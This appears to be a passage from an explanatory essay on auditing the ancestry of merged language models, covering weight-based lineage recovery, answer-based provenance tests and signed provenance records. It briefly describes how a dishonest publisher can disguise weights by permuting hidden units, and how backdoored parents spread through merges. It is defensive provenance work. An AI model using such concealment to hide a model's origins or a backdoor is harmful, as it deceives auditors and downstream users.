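Larger merges take more work to audit. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) lists three parents, the DeepSeek models R1-0528, R1 and V3-0324. The model card, *DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera*, gives the merged model's size as 671 billion parameters and describes its construction, which TNG calls Assembly of Experts, as relatively fine-grained. An auditor would therefore probably have to fit each tensor separately.

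Even at one byte per parameter, the release and its parents take up about 2.7 terabytes, not counting the pre-trained model they derive from. For the two-parent predecessor, TNG Technology Consulting's *DeepSeek R1T Chimera* (2025) refers readers to a paper for the construction details. An auditor would look there for the rule that assigns tensors to parents.

### Recovering parents from the weights

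If the model card names no parents, an auditor who has the weights can look for models with similar weights. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* reconstructs family trees for a whole collection of models without running them. The closer two models are in the tree, the more similar their weights. In a test family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them in the tree.

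The distance between two neighbouring models doesn't show which came first, so the method also measures how many extreme values their weights contain. That number rises during pre-training and falls during fine-tuning. An algorithm then chooses the set of parent-child links with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links whose direction conflicts with this measurement.

Each test used five families of image models, 105 models in all, and a link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was between 85% and 100% per family when all the models had ordinary fine-tuning, and 90% when some had LoRA instead. The method requires knowing beforehand which models are pre-trained and which are fine-tuned.

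The method assigns each model only one parent. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers found it straightforward to identify both parents of a merged model, but they left a full extension to later work.

*Neural Lineage* (2024) also looks for one parent. It trains a detector to score how closely a model resembles each candidate, using the weights, the model's internal features or both. The detector almost perfectly recognised models whose true parent was not among the candidates, but including these models lowered its accuracy in one test on small photographs.

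Bin Adil and Aamir wanted a check that anybody could run on a laptop, so their tool downloads only a sample of each model. It chooses positions by a rule that depends on a matrix's role, layer and size, so samples from different models come from matching positions. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB and takes about two minutes. The tool compares the sample with samples from 37 well-known base models and gives a probability for each.

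The researchers tested the method on real models whose makers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent for all 13 models and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Even if those comparisons were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, which would produce many false alarms in a scan of thousands of models.

This scan is weakest on merges. It reports a likely merge only when a model matches two different families, but the parents in an ordinary merge share a base and so a family. The scan of AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from a merge, found the right family but couldn't narrow the result further. The tool's coefficient fit can separate parents within a family, but only if the auditor supplies the right candidates.

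An auditor could collect candidates by looking up every model on Hugging Face that declares the same base. At two minutes each, a thousand candidates would take about 33 hours, and the search would miss any parent whose publisher didn't declare a base. The method could still work for a deleted parent if an archive had saved a compressed sample of it before the deletion. Each sample takes up only about 1.5 MB.

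A dishonest publisher can also disguise the weights by reordering the network's hidden units, so that comparing them directly with the parents' weights no longer works. Reordering doesn't change the strengths of a matrix's main directions (its singular values), so Bin Adil and Aamir compare those as well. A model that matches a candidate parent on singular values but not on weights is worth investigating further. Neither comparison works for distillation, which leaves no link in the weights.

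### Testing for parents through the model's answers

Some companies offer a model only as an online service, so auditors can't compare its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares answers instead. The test gives the suspect model and a possible parent many random prompts and counts how often they agree. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with models that cannot be its parents. It reports a relationship only if the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent. Each test checks one possible parent.

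Repeating a paired test over a long list of candidate parents produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly identifying an unrelated model as a parent, 50 independent tests on unrelated models would produce at least one false alarm about 92% of the time.

In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test all the candidate ancestors of a suspect model together. They give 100,000 unfinished sentences to the suspect and every candidate, and measure how much each candidate's continuations differ from the suspect's. They then test whether the closest candidate is closer than would be likely by chance if all the candidates were equally related to the suspect. If so, they add it to the set of likely ancestors and repeat the test with the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

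When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set the method selected contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models. The method therefore allows for several ancestors, and it needs only the models' answers. Its guarantee holds only as the number of prompts becomes large, and when Qiu and colleagues used too few, results fell below the guaranteed level.

However, these two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent in a chain of fine-tuning, and the other candidates were unrelated models. Finding a merged model's parents is harder because they usually have many siblings from the same base, which would also resemble the merged model, so the set might include many siblings too. The number of prompts the test needs also grows with the inverse square of the gap between true ancestors and the rest, so a parent whose gap is a third as wide needs nine times as many prompts. I expect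 the test to miss parents with small merging coefficients first.

### What signed records would add

A signed provenance record would let an auditor start from a reliable list of parents instead of reconstructing one. It could contain the merge recipe, the seed, the software version, and cryptographic hashes of each parent and the released model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. The publisher's digital signature would show who made the record and that nobody had changed it since it was signed.

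A parent can change without changing its name, so a hash of each parent lets an auditor check whether a downloaded file is the one that went into the merge. If a parent has been deleted, its hash can't restore it but can confirm that a saved copy is genuine. If each parent has its own record, the auditor can follow the hashes back through earlier merges.

Hugging Face supports signatures on uploads, and the upload of *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* is labelled "verified". The signature shows where the files came from, but not how the uploader made them.

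A signed statement of how a model was merged can still be false. But anyone with the parents' files, the random seed and the same software versions can rerun the merge and compare hashes, so a publisher who lies about the recipe risks being caught. If rounding differs between machines, the hashes won't match even when the publisher is honest, and the auditor has to compare the weights directly. Alternatively, a trusted service could perform the merge and sign the result.

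The closest current practice to recording a merged model's parents is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, data and software behind a system. The SPDX 3.0 standard has a format for it. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* found that practitioners resist these lists because they don't know about them, find them hard to implement or don't want the extra work. Generating the lists automatically solves only part of the problem, because fields missing from a model's metadata are also missing from its list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) generated lists from metadata and deliberately left these gaps unfilled. Merging software is better placed to record a model's parents because it already has the parents, the recipe and the seed when it runs.

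Signed records would help most after somebody discovers a backdoored model. Anyone could then search the records for merges that include that exact file and warn the people who use them. The records would identify the backdoored parent and its descendants, but not the trigger, what the backdoor does or whether it survived a particular merge. Until the backdoor is discovered, a careful attacker's signature would be valid.
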